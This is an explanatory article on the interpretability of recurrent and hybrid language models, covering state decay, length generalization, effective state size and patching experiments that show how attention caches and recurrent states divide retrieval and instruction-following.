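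The features also depend on the training run. When Young retrained the autoencoder from different random starts, fewer than 1% of the features had a close match in another run. The number of features that resembled the model's writes, and the number that did not, varied by only 4% to 12%. A feature for punctuation in lists may therefore usefully describe part of the state without being a unit that the model uses.

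Another approach uses transcoders, sparse networks trained to imitate a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations. A 2026 blog post, *Mambacoders find interpretable Mamba feature circuits*, applies them to a four-layer Mamba trained on children's stories. One feature activated after a mention of eating toast for breakfast, and artificially activating it changed the continuation of "I'm so" from "excited" to "hungry". This is a single example in a very small model. The transcoder also imitates the whole Mamba block, so its features do not show whether information came from the recurrent state or from the current token alone.

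## What happens to the state over long inputs

A concept in the recurrent state is useful only if it lasts until the model uses it at a later token. Whether it lasts that long depends on the decay factors in between.

### How a token's trace fades

If a head multiplies its state by the same decay α at every token, a share αⁿ of a token's contribution remains after n more tokens. Setting this share to one half gives the half-life:

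n = ln 2 / (−ln α)

The half-life is about 7 tokens at α = 0.9, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999.

In Mamba, the decay changes from token to token, so how long a trace lasts depends on the text that follows it. Suppose a head has α = 0.999 at ordinary words and 0.1 at newlines. One newline fades the state as much as 2,300 ordinary words. The trace of "attic" may stay strong for hundreds of words in the middle of a long paragraph, but if a newline follows immediately, the head loses 90% of it at once. Another head with a smaller gate at newlines may keep almost all of the trace.

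In some heads, the contribution of early tokens barely fades. *Stuffed Mamba* examined eight heads in layer 38 of Mamba-2 370M and found three that still held more than 99.7% of the first token's contribution after 8,000 tokens. At that rate, the contribution's half-life would be at least 1.8 million tokens.

### Better recall at both ends of a list

In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) gave Falcon-Mamba-7B lists of 8 to 128 short statements, such as "Mike likes Sara", then repeated the first two words of one statement and checked whether the model supplied the third. Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, highest near the beginning and end of the list and lowest in the middle. Decay alone would not produce this curve, because it would make recall steadily worse with distance.

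To explain the good recall of early statements, the researchers looked for channels that fade very slowly, defined as those in which more than 70% of the state coordinates kept at least 70% of the earliest contribution until the question. These channels were concentrated in a few layers, especially layer 17. In the three layers with the most slow channels, the researchers set those channels' decay factors to zero at the first statement, which clears what they held. Recall of the first statement dropped sharply, while the same change to an equal number of random channels had little effect. The slow channels therefore help the model recall early items.

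Good recall at the end of the list was more fragile. When the researchers put random tokens between the list and the question, accuracy fell at every position, but most for the latest statements. This fits the update rule, because few decay steps had followed those statements before the random tokens were added.

Using the same verb in every statement deepened the dip in the middle. Airlangga and colleagues attribute this to increased forgetting, but they also report that the most repetitive inputs had smaller selection gates, which slow fading. Repetition makes the statements more alike, so interference between similar write addresses could explain the deeper dip.

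Transformers can produce U-shaped recall curves too, so the shape alone is not a sign of a fixed-size state.

### The pull of the first token

*First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* sampled 200 channels per layer in Falcon-Mamba-7B and found that the large hidden attention weight on the first token develops with depth. Early layers spread the weight over many tokens, while in the last layers the first token receives more weight than nearly all the others.

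The paper explains this with a mathematical model in which time stands for depth in the network, not position in the text. In the simplest version, all layers are identical and all channels share one gate and one decay rate. The vectors of later tokens then almost always converge to the first token's direction or its exact opposite. This result describes how residual stream vectors become more alike from layer to layer, so it doesn't show that a recurrent state retains the first token over a long text.

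### How strongly a token can move later states

Control engineers call a system controllable if its inputs can steer its state anywhere. Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model*, apply a related measure to Mamba-1. For the token at position k, they add up the size of its possible effect on a layer's output at that token and every later one:

influence(k) = Σ_{j ≥ k} |C_j (Ā_j ⋯ Ā_{k+1}) B_k|

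Here Ā_j is the decay at token j. In a 130-million-parameter model, the average score in the last third of the layers was 11.4 times that in the first third. In two models with 2.8 billion parameters, it was 6.3 and 6.7 times as high. The larger models had higher scores overall.

The results for position are harder to interpret. The paper's abstract reports a strong bias towards recent tokens, but in the experiments, later tokens had only 0.75 to 0.97 times the influence of early ones. The formula favours early tokens because more outputs follow them. With a constant decay of 0.99 and equally good address matches throughout, the first of 50 tokens would score about 40 times as high as the last. The program also omits the selection gate from the write and adds absolute values, so effects that would cancel out count in full. The texts were short prompts with at most 40 generated tokens, so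 the scores are weak evidence about long inputs.

### A state that never learned to forget

A recurrent model can process a text of any length, but its predictions often become much worse when the text is longer than those it was trained on. *Stuffed Mamba* tested this in 2024 by hiding a five-digit passkey in long texts. Every Mamba-2 model except the smallest found it almost every time in texts of up to 8,000 tokens. Beyond 16,000 tokens they did badly or failed completely, even when the passkey was near the end, where fading can't explain the loss because the model had just read it.

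According to the paper, the models never learned to forget because their states are so large that they could keep nearly everything in a training text without much interference. In longer texts, old contributions build up and obscure recent ones.

Two experiments support this. In the first, a model trained on texts of 512 tokens improved its recall within that length as training continued, while its recall in longer texts got worse. In the second, the researchers made trained models forget more without retraining them. One method multiplies every decay by 0.9999 and every write address by 0.75. The extra decay alone leaves 45% of a contribution after 8,000 tokens and 4% after 32,000. Another method takes the state from r tokens ago, fades it by the decays since then, and subtracts it from the current state, which leaves only the contributions of the last r tokens. Both methods reduced the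 prediction error on long texts, but the first worsened predictions on short texts.

The training length a model needed to learn to forget grew linearly with the size of its state, by about 5,200 tokens for each additional million numbers. For Mamba-2 370M, whose state has 12.6 million numbers, the fitted line gives about 61,000 tokens. After further training on longer texts, this model could find a passkey in texts of 256,000 tokens. The filler in these texts was repetitive, so the state did not have to hold 256,000 tokens' worth of information.

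*Stuffed Mamba* gives the original training length of the released models as 8,000 tokens, but later papers, including one co-written by Albert Gu, who co-created Mamba-2, give 2,048. If the later figure is right, the models handled the passkey test at about four times their training length, and they failed later, relative to that length, than the paper suggests.

### States that training never reached

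Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, propose a different explanation, the unexplored states hypothesis. Training normally starts every text from a state of zeros, so the model learns to work only with states that can arise within one training text. A longer text can produce states unlike any of these. In Mamba-2 130M, for example, the spread of the state's values almost doubled between token 2,048 and token 8,192.

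To test the hypothesis, they trained the released Mamba-2 models for another 100 steps, about 0.02% of the original training, with different starting states. The table shows whether the models could then process 32,000 tokens without their predictions getting worse.

| Starting state in the further training | 370M | 780M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, with the same spread everywhere | Slight improvement | Fails | Fails |
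| Random noise, fitted to each head's final states | Large improvement | Large improvement | Fails |
| Final state of a different text | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Final state of the preceding part of the same text | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The methods worked better when their starting states were closer to those that arise in real texts. The third method, which Buitrago Ruiz and Gu call State Passing, doesn't require long training texts. After 500 training steps with it, models trained on texts of about 2,000 tokens could process texts of 128,000 tokens.

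A model could pass this test by using only the most recent text, so the researchers also tested recall. They fine-tuned a 780-million-parameter model on passkey texts of 2,048 tokens, with its state starting from fitted noise. The model then found the passkey every time in texts of 256,000 tokens. In a copying test, State Passing raised a small model's accuracy from 27% to 47% on strings of 300 tokens, at least three times the length of its training strings.

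### How to distinguish the two explanations

Both explanations describe overfitting to short texts and predict that longer training texts will help. They differ on what goes wrong in the state. *Stuffed Mamba* argues that the state holds too much old material, while Buitrago Ruiz and Gu argue that it takes on values the model has not learned to use, regardless of how much old material it holds.

Most of the experiments fit both explanations. Subtracting an old state removes old material, but it also brings the state closer to what a short text would produce. State Passing exposes the model to new states and also rewards forgetting, because the earlier text is irrelevant to the new one.

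Buitrago Ruiz and Gu also measured how much a model's prediction changes when they remove the beginning of a text. The measure is 0 if the predicted probabilities stay the same and 1 if they have no overlap. In the models that failed on long texts, removing very distant tokens changed the predictions greatly. State Passing reduced this effect, which would fit with the models having learned to forget. But they could also have kept the old material and learned to ignore it when predicting.

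One result supports the explanation that models fail on long inputs because they reach states they didn't encounter in training. After State Passing, the numbers in Mamba-2's state were larger overall at almost every position, yet the model no longer failed. So large values alone don't cause the failure, though their size doesn't show how many old tokens the state still holds.

Comparing the decay factors before and after State Passing would show whether old tokens fade faster afterwards. If they don't, better forgetting can't explain the improvement. A stricter test would replay the original model's writes and decays, so that the states stay exactly the same, and retrain only the parts that read them. If the model then handled long texts, the information must already have been in the states in an unfamiliar form. If it still failed, interference from old material would be the more likely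 cause. Both problems could also be present.

### How much of the state is in use

A large state may hold little useful information. The state size N is only an upper limit on the rank of the attention-form weights that connect earlier inputs to later outputs. *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size* (Parnichkun, Tumma and colleagues, 2025) estimates the actual rank of these weights for a given text and calls it the effective state size. A recurrence that produces the same outputs needs a state at least this large.

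In small models trained on associative recall, effective state size per stored pair predicted accuracy much better than nominal state size. Some models used nearly all of a small state and needed a larger one, while others had enough room but never learned to use it. The models that Yarden and colleagues tested on phone books also had room for the answer but stored it poorly.

In Falcon-Mamba-7B, effective state size drops at tokens that separate stretches of text, which fits the large gates that some Mamba heads have at boundaries. Parnichkun and colleagues also trained four one-billion-parameter models. The drops were clearest in the model with softmax attention, weaker with input-dependent decay, barely detectable with fixed decay and absent with no decay. The models' ability to recall word pairs from earlier in a text followed nearly the same order.

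Which part of the state the model uses also changes with the text. In Mamba-1, each channel's output is an exact sum of contributions from its 16 coordinates. *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models* (Bhattacharya, 2026) found that about two coordinates carry most of the output in the first and last layers, and five to eight in the middle layers. At the most affected layers, choosing the best eight coordinates separately for each 1,024-token passage gave about half the error of using the same eight for every passage. Holding the write address B at its average removed most of this variation, but holding the selection gate at its average did not. The slowest coordinates varied most, because their contents depend on a longer stretch of text.

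*Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression* (Shang, Cao and Han, 2026) measured how each Mamba-2 head's state is spread over its 128 possible directions. The median effective rank was only 1.16 to 1.33 across models. The dominant direction was close to the average write address, so the largest part of a typical state is something like a running average of the text.

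The other 126 or so directions also hold information. When the researchers kept only 16 of them in the smallest model, perplexity rose by 58%. Small components of the state can matter a lot if the layer reads them strongly. Shang and colleagues therefore kept the directions that were important for both writing and reading. The table shows average results for five models with 130 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Recall means finding a five-digit number in a text of 512 tokens.

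| | Increase in perplexity | Share of original recall kept |
|---|---|---|
| Half the state, divided equally among layers | 0.8 | 69% |
| Half the state, with more for layers that need it | 0.3 | 97% |
| A quarter of the state, divided equally | 3.0 | 5% |
| A quarter of the state, with more for layers that need it | 1.3 | 77% |

Recall depends on a few layers. In the smallest model, compressing layer 4, 10 or 14 to eight directions lowered recall by 34 to 67 percentage points, while compressing any other layer lowered it by at most 5. Layers 4, 10 and 14 also spread their content over the most directions. Averaging over the whole model would hide these differences between layers.

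These tests all used texts of at most 2,048 tokens, so they don't show whether the unused directions fill up in longer texts. A larger state also doesn't guarantee better memory. *Naju* (2026) compared several recurrent designs on tests of keeping and overwriting information, and found that state size alone did not determine their ranking.

### How Transformers fail on long texts

Transformers also get worse beyond their training length, but a full key-value cache still holds an entry for every earlier token, and the problem is finding the right one. A key with a score of 10 gets 89% of the softmax weight against 1,000 keys with a score of 1, but only 7% against 100,000. The entry has not changed, so a query that matched it with a score of 15 would still give it 92% of the weight against those 100,000 keys. In a recurrent state, a sharper query can't restore a contribution that has faded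 or separate two stored at the same address.

Transformers can have a problem similar to unexplored states. When a Transformer rotates queries and keys by position, a longer text produces combinations of angles that never occurred in training. *Stuffed Mamba* notes that many methods for extending Transformers to longer texts change how they encode position. This can make old entries usable again because the cache still holds them. A recurrent model would have to reread the text to recover what its state has lost.

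## Models that combine recurrent layers with attention

A hybrid model keeps both a growing cache and a set of fixed-size states. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (Bandarkar, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the leading design among the best open-weight models. The largest example is Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) lists Kimi Delta Attention, a type of recurrent layer, as one of the model's two main architectural updates. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, 69 of the model's 93 layers use it and the other 24 are attention layers. K3.1 Pro, from November 2026, keeps the 69 recurrent layers but uses sparse attention in the other 24, which attend only to selected tokens.

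Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models use Mamba-2 layers, a few attention layers, and expert layers that process each token separately. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) gives speed as the reason for having so few attention layers. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) extends the same design to 550 billion parameters.

The table counts only the layers that move information between tokens. The figures for Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-H come from *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), those for Nemotron 3 Nano from *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), and those for Granite from Bandarkar and colleagues.

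| | Type of recurrent layer | Recurrent layers | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Kimi Delta Attention | 69 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Gated DeltaNet | 45 | 15 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Mamba-2 | 23 | 6 |
| Nemotron-H-8B | Mamba-2 | 24 | 4 |
| Granite-4.0-H-Micro | Mamba-2 | 36 | 4 |

Attention layers are outnumbered in these models, but their caches take up most of the memory on long texts. With the dimensions given in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), each Mamba-2 layer's state holds 1,048,576 numbers, and each attention layer caches 512 numbers per token. An attention layer's cache therefore reaches the size of a Mamba-2 layer's state at 2,048 tokens and is about 49 times as large at 100,000.

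### Sequential and parallel designs

All the models in the table are sequential hybrids, in which each layer is either recurrent or an attention layer. The Falcon-H1 models are parallel hybrids. Each of their blocks runs attention and Mamba-2 on the same residual stream vector r and adds both results:

r′ = r + attention(r) + recurrence(r)

In a sequential hybrid, an attention layer receives a vector that contains what the recurrent layers below it have read from their states, so its queries, keys and values can all depend on that information. In a parallel block, attention and recurrence can affect each other only from the next block on.

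Sequential hybrids also differ in which type of layer comes last. Qwen3.5 repeats a group of three recurrent layers and one attention layer, so its last layer is attention. Kimi K3 has attention at every fourth layer up to layer 92, and also at layer 93, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*. In Nemotron-H-8B, by contrast, five Mamba-2 layers follow the last attention layer and can still change the answer.

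### Removing one kind of layer

The simplest way to study what recurrent and attention layers each contribute is to switch off every layer of one kind. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) did this in two small hybrid models in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and accuracy on MMLU, an exam with four choices per question.

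| | Unmodified | Recurrence removed | Attention removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, perplexity | 7.6 | 268,337 | 625 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B, perplexity | 5.6 | 295 | 17.7 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, MMLU | 48.9% | 25.0% | 21.4% |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B, MMLU | 56.8% | 22.4% | 22.8% |

Removing recurrence damaged general prediction far more than removing attention did. The exam scores don't show which component matters more, because removing either one reduced both models' scores to chance. The comparison is fairer in Falcon-H1, where the researchers removed one of the two paths from all 36 blocks and left everything else in place. In Qwen3.5, they removed 18 recurrent layers but only six attention layers, and each removal also took out the part of the layer that processes tokens separately.

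In *Balancing Memory Pathways*, Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured retrieval and general prediction separately in Qwen3.5. On questions that require finding a fact in a text, removing attention raised the prediction loss by 5.3 and removing recurrence raised it by 1.5. On ordinary book text, removing recurrence had the larger effect, raising the loss by 3.7, compared with 1.3 for removing attention.

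These numbers are a poor measure of how much each component remembers. When Borobia and colleagues removed six randomly chosen layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B, perplexity rose to 204,370 in a trial where the first layer was among those removed, but averaged only about 350 in trials where it was not. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) removed the first three layers of Qwen3.5-9B, which are all recurrent. Accuracy on a retrieval task fell from 100% to zero, and perplexity rose from 10.6 to about 60,000. When they replaced these layers with a fitted linear map, accuracy returned to 100% and perplexity fell to 44.7.

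The linear map processes each token separately, so it cannot carry information from one token to the next. Most of the damage from removing these layers must therefore have come from losing their effect on the current token's vector, not from losing information about earlier tokens.

### Cutting off the past

Lee and colleagues ran a more precise experiment, which kept every layer running but blocked one of the routes that carry information from earlier text. They gave Qwen3.5-4B a document followed by a question. In one condition, they reset the recurrent states before the question, so the model could access the document only through attention. In another, they restricted attention to tokens from the start of the question onward, so information from the document could arrive only through the recurrent states. Accuracy was 30.2% with both routes open, 20.2% with attention alone and 5.1% with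 the recurrent states alone.

The model relied less on attention when the answer did not appear word for word in the document. Attention alone preserved 46% of the full accuracy in those cases, compared with 63% when the answer did appear. It preserved 60% when one piece of evidence was enough and 50% when the question needed several.

Part of the imbalance comes from training. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy with attention alone to 25.0% but left accuracy with the recurrent states alone at 5.0%. Adding a training objective that blocked attention to the earlier text made the model use its recurrent states more. With both attention and the recurrent states available, its accuracy was 3.9 percentage points higher than after ordinary fine-tuning with the same amount of computation.

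In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) found a sharper division in Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B. They had each model read a short context, then kept only its cache or only its recurrent states before asking a question. The models kept 64% to 98% of their accuracy at retrieving a dictionary value or list item with the cache alone, but retrieved nothing correctly with the recurrent states alone.

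Instructions about how to respond showed the opposite pattern. After a context instructing them to answer only in a particular language, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy at following the instruction with the recurrent states alone, but only about 1% with the cache alone. A model with only the cache could still report the requested language when asked, but it could, for example, name French and then answer a greeting in English.

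Dropping one store puts a model in a condition that never occurs in normal use, which could explain some of these failures. Afendulev and colleagues therefore combined the cache from one context with the recurrent states from another. Each context had its own dictionary and language instruction. In at least 99% of cases, the model answered with the value from the cache's context, in the language specified by the recurrent states' context. Because both stores came from complete texts, this is better evidence than dropping one that they have different effects.

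Using only their recurrent states, models often wrongly confirmed that "sleep" had been in a list containing "bed", "pillow" and "dream". After "sunflower" and "moonlight", they often accepted "sunlight", but they rarely accepted a compound when only one of its parts had appeared. These errors could occur if related words have overlapping codes in the state, but the researchers did not examine the codes.

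### A few heads that find the answer

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, traced much of the retrieval difference between Transformers and recurrent models to a small number of heads. They began with multiple-choice questions, where the model has to match the right option to its letter. The process has two steps:

1. A gather head collects the words of each option into the vector of the option's last token, usually a newline.
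2. In a later layer, an aggregate head at the end of the prompt reads these newline vectors and gives most weight to the one for the right option.

In a Llama-3.1-8B model with its later layers removed, disabling either of two such heads lowered MMLU accuracy from 66% to about 25%, no better than guessing. Scores on tests that depend mainly on stored knowledge hardly changed. Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 models used the same two steps, but their heads spread weight onto neighbouring tokens, and they needed more heads. At about the same time, Arora and colleagues found different retrieval methods in the two architectures. Bick and colleagues attribute the disagreement to Arora's team using very shallow models and artificial tasks.

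In hybrid models, attention performs the second step. In Zamba2-7B, which has about six Mamba-2 layers for each attention layer, researchers blocked nine attention heads at the end of the prompt from attending to earlier tokens. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while accuracy on the knowledge tests stayed at about 70%.

They also tested whether restoring attention in one layer would help a recurrent model. They trained each layer of a Mamba-2 model separately to imitate the matching layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The assembled model scored 33% on MMLU, compared with Llama's 67%. Putting Llama's original layer 17 back raised the score to 50%, closing half the gap, and restoring just one head from that layer raised it to 44%. For most other layers, the same replacement had little effect or lowered the score. But a version of this model trained as a whole scored 60.7%, so the experiment is better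 evidence of where the weakness is than of how large it normally is.

### Recurrent layers build the query

Attention can find an entry only if the query matches the entry's key. Zeng and colleagues studied where that query comes from. They listed eight pairs in each prompt, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. In Qwen3.5-9B, the ability to answer first appeared at attention layer 19.

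Removing the contribution of the three recurrent layers just before layer 19 cut the share of layer 19's attention on the correct entry from 83% to 6%. Accuracy stayed at 100% because later attention layers found the answer instead, so measuring accuracy alone would make the recurrent layers look irrelevant.

The researchers then took two prompts with the same list but different questions, and copied the output of the three recurrent layers at the last token from one prompt to the other. In 99% of cases, the model answered the question from the prompt the output came from. Copying the output of any other group of recurrent layers had no effect. Substitution can reveal what a component does while it is working, whereas removal shows only whether the model can manage without it, which can mislead when there is a backup.

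Further tests showed that these layers mainly affect the query. Layer 19 gave the most weight to the correct entry on only about half the prompts when its query was computed without their contribution, but did so on every prompt when its keys were computed without it. Copying the three layers' recurrent states just before the last token also switched the answer in 99% of cases, so the states held the name of the requested key. They needed to hold it only briefly, because each prompt ended with a phrase like "The value of mango is".

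Different kinds of recurrent layers seem to do the same job in different models. The researchers replaced two groups of Mamba-2 layers in a seven-billion-parameter Granite model with the three Gated DeltaNet layers from Qwen3.5-9B, after fitting linear maps between the two models' activations. Accuracy was 94%, compared with zero when they removed the Mamba-2 layers without replacing them and 18% when they inserted the Qwen layers with their recurrence switched off.

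Larger models can spread this work across more layers. In Qwen3.5-27B, copying any single group of recurrent layers failed to redirect the answer. Copying five groups together redirected it in 98% of cases, yet accuracy stayed at 100% when all five were removed.

### Finding the ball through its owner

In those prompts, the question names the key. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, studied questions for which the model must first work out the key. For example, a prompt might say that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden, then ask "Where is the ball?" The question doesn't mention Alice, so the model must find the ball's owner and then use her name to find the place.

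A vector copied from the end of such a prompt could contain the owner's name, the answer itself, or a pointer to the line that contains the answer. Kale and colleagues distinguished these possibilities by copying the residual stream vector at the last token from one story, the donor, into another, the recipient. In their example, the donor's question is about the ball, which belongs to Alice, and line 14 of that story places her in the office. The recipient's question is about a pen, and the correct answer is the bedroom. In the recipient, Alice is in the garden, Bob is in the kitchen according to line 14, and Carol is in the hall.

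| What the copied vector contributes | Answer it should favour in the recipient |
|---|---|
| The donor's finished answer | Office |
| The computed key, Alice | Garden |
| A pointer to line 14 | Kitchen |
| None of these | Hall has no special advantage |

The recipient gives no location for the ball's owner, so a vector that carried only the word "ball" would not lead to the garden. The researchers measured how much each place's score rose compared with the hall's. They also rotated the places through the roles, so a general preference for gardens could not produce the result. The names here are illustrative, and most tests used lists of 17 facts with arbitrary letter codes and numbers.

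The researchers repeated the copy at every layer of twelve models. In Nemotron-H-8B, which has 52 layers, the last attention layer is layer 40. Copying a vector into the input of layer 40 made the answer for the computed key about 3.1 times as likely relative to the comparison answer, and the answer on the matching line about 1.4 times as likely. The vector therefore carries mainly the key, with a weaker pointer to the line. A vector copied from just after layer 40 no longer favoured the answer for the key and instead favoured the donor's own answer.

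The same change occurred in all twelve models. The key had its greatest effect at the input to the layer that did most to turn it into an answer, and that layer always contained attention. In Nemotron-H-8B, attention layers accounted for 95% of the rise in the donor's answer. After this step, the key had lost some or all of its effect on the answer, but a linear probe could still identify it in every model, so a probe would have missed the change.

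### What each kind of layer contributes

Kale and colleagues tested whether recurrent layers deliver the key by using two donors that differed only in the owner, Alice or Bob. They replaced the outputs of selected recurrent layers in the Alice run with those from the Bob run, then copied the resulting vector into the recipient.

In Nemotron-H-8B, replacing three selected layers left only 10% of Alice's effect, while replacing three comparison layers left 72%. The selected layers are therefore necessary for finding Alice. The evidence that they supply Bob's name is weaker, because they produced 31% of Bob's normal effect, compared with 26% for the comparison layers. In a Granite model, replacing a single recurrent layer left only 18% of the original key's effect.

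In Nemotron-H-8B, eight of the 32 attention heads in layer 40 reproduced almost all of the key's effect on the answer. When the researchers instead replaced these heads' outputs with those from the donor story, most of the effect disappeared. The heads were therefore looking up the key among the recipient's facts, not passing on a result from the donor.

This sequence can happen more than once. In Nemotron 3 Nano, the key loses much of its effect at attention layer 33, regains some of it, mainly at recurrent layer 37, and loses it again at attention layer 42. After the researchers disrupted the key before layer 33, replacing layer 37's output removed 64% of the effect that remained at layer 42.

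### Looking up a fact after the last attention layer

The recurrent layers after the last attention layer can no longer use attention to retrieve information. Kale and colleagues tested whether these layers can retrieve a fact from their own states.

Suppose the story again places Alice in the garden and Bob in the kitchen, and the question leads to Alice. At the last token, the researchers replaced the states of all the recurrent layers after the last attention layer. The replacement states came either from a prompt with the same facts or from one in which Alice and Bob had swapped places. Both prompts asked about Carol's cup, so neither had Alice's location as its answer. If the layers look up Alice in their states, the states from the swapped prompt should make the model favour the kitchen.

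In Nemotron-H-8B, the exchange made the kitchen 2.7 times as likely relative to the garden, and it favoured the kitchen in all 200 stories. Exchanging two places irrelevant to the question changed the odds by a factor of only 1.06. When the researchers also moved the facts to different lines, the answer followed the person's name, not the line. The effects were smaller in three other hybrids, with factors of about 1.3 to 1.7.

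The exchange did not normally change the top answer, because the last attention layer had already ranked the garden well ahead of the kitchen. When the researchers skipped that layer's update at the last token, the exchange moved the kitchen to first place in an additional 22% of stories in Nemotron-H-8B, but only 1.4% in Nemotron 3 Nano. These results are compatible with the zero accuracy that Afendulev and colleagues found without the cache, because a state can shift the odds without supplying the answer by itself, and the two teams tested different models.

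Three of the seven hybrids showed no effect. One of them, RecurrentGemma-9B, has a vector as its state and does not store outer products that a key could address. The other two, Nemotron-H-47B and Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, use Mamba-2 layers, as do the models that showed the effect. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 did show it, although its developers made that model by shrinking the 12B one. The effect also depends on the task, since Nemotron-H-8B did not show it when the places were multi-digit room numbers. It is therefore not possible to tell from the architecture alone whether a hybrid looks up facts this way.

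### Describing what a hybrid holds about the past

An attention map of a hybrid model can show that most of the last token's attention went to "attic", but not that recurrent layers supplied "lamp" as the search term or that a recurrent state is keeping the answer in French. In Nemotron-H-8B, the map would also omit anything the last five recurrent layers retrieve afterwards.

Like the attention cache, the recurrent state holds only part of the information the model uses. Young's WriteSAE features for Qwen3.5, for example, describe what its Gated DeltaNet heads write to the recurrent state, but the exact word a later answer needs may be available only from the cache. The cache entry for a word such as "attic" can also include information that recurrent layers carried from earlier words, so the cache is not a purely attention-based record.

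Even within the residual stream, findings from one layer may not hold at the next. Bandarkar and colleagues measured how similarly models represent translations of the same sentence. In ordinary Transformers, the similarity rose smoothly towards the middle layers and then fell. In hybrids, it changed abruptly around attention layers, most of all at the first one. To find where a hybrid has stored the lamp's location, a researcher therefore needs to test the cache and the recurrent states separately, at several depths, and preferably by swapping them between matched texts.
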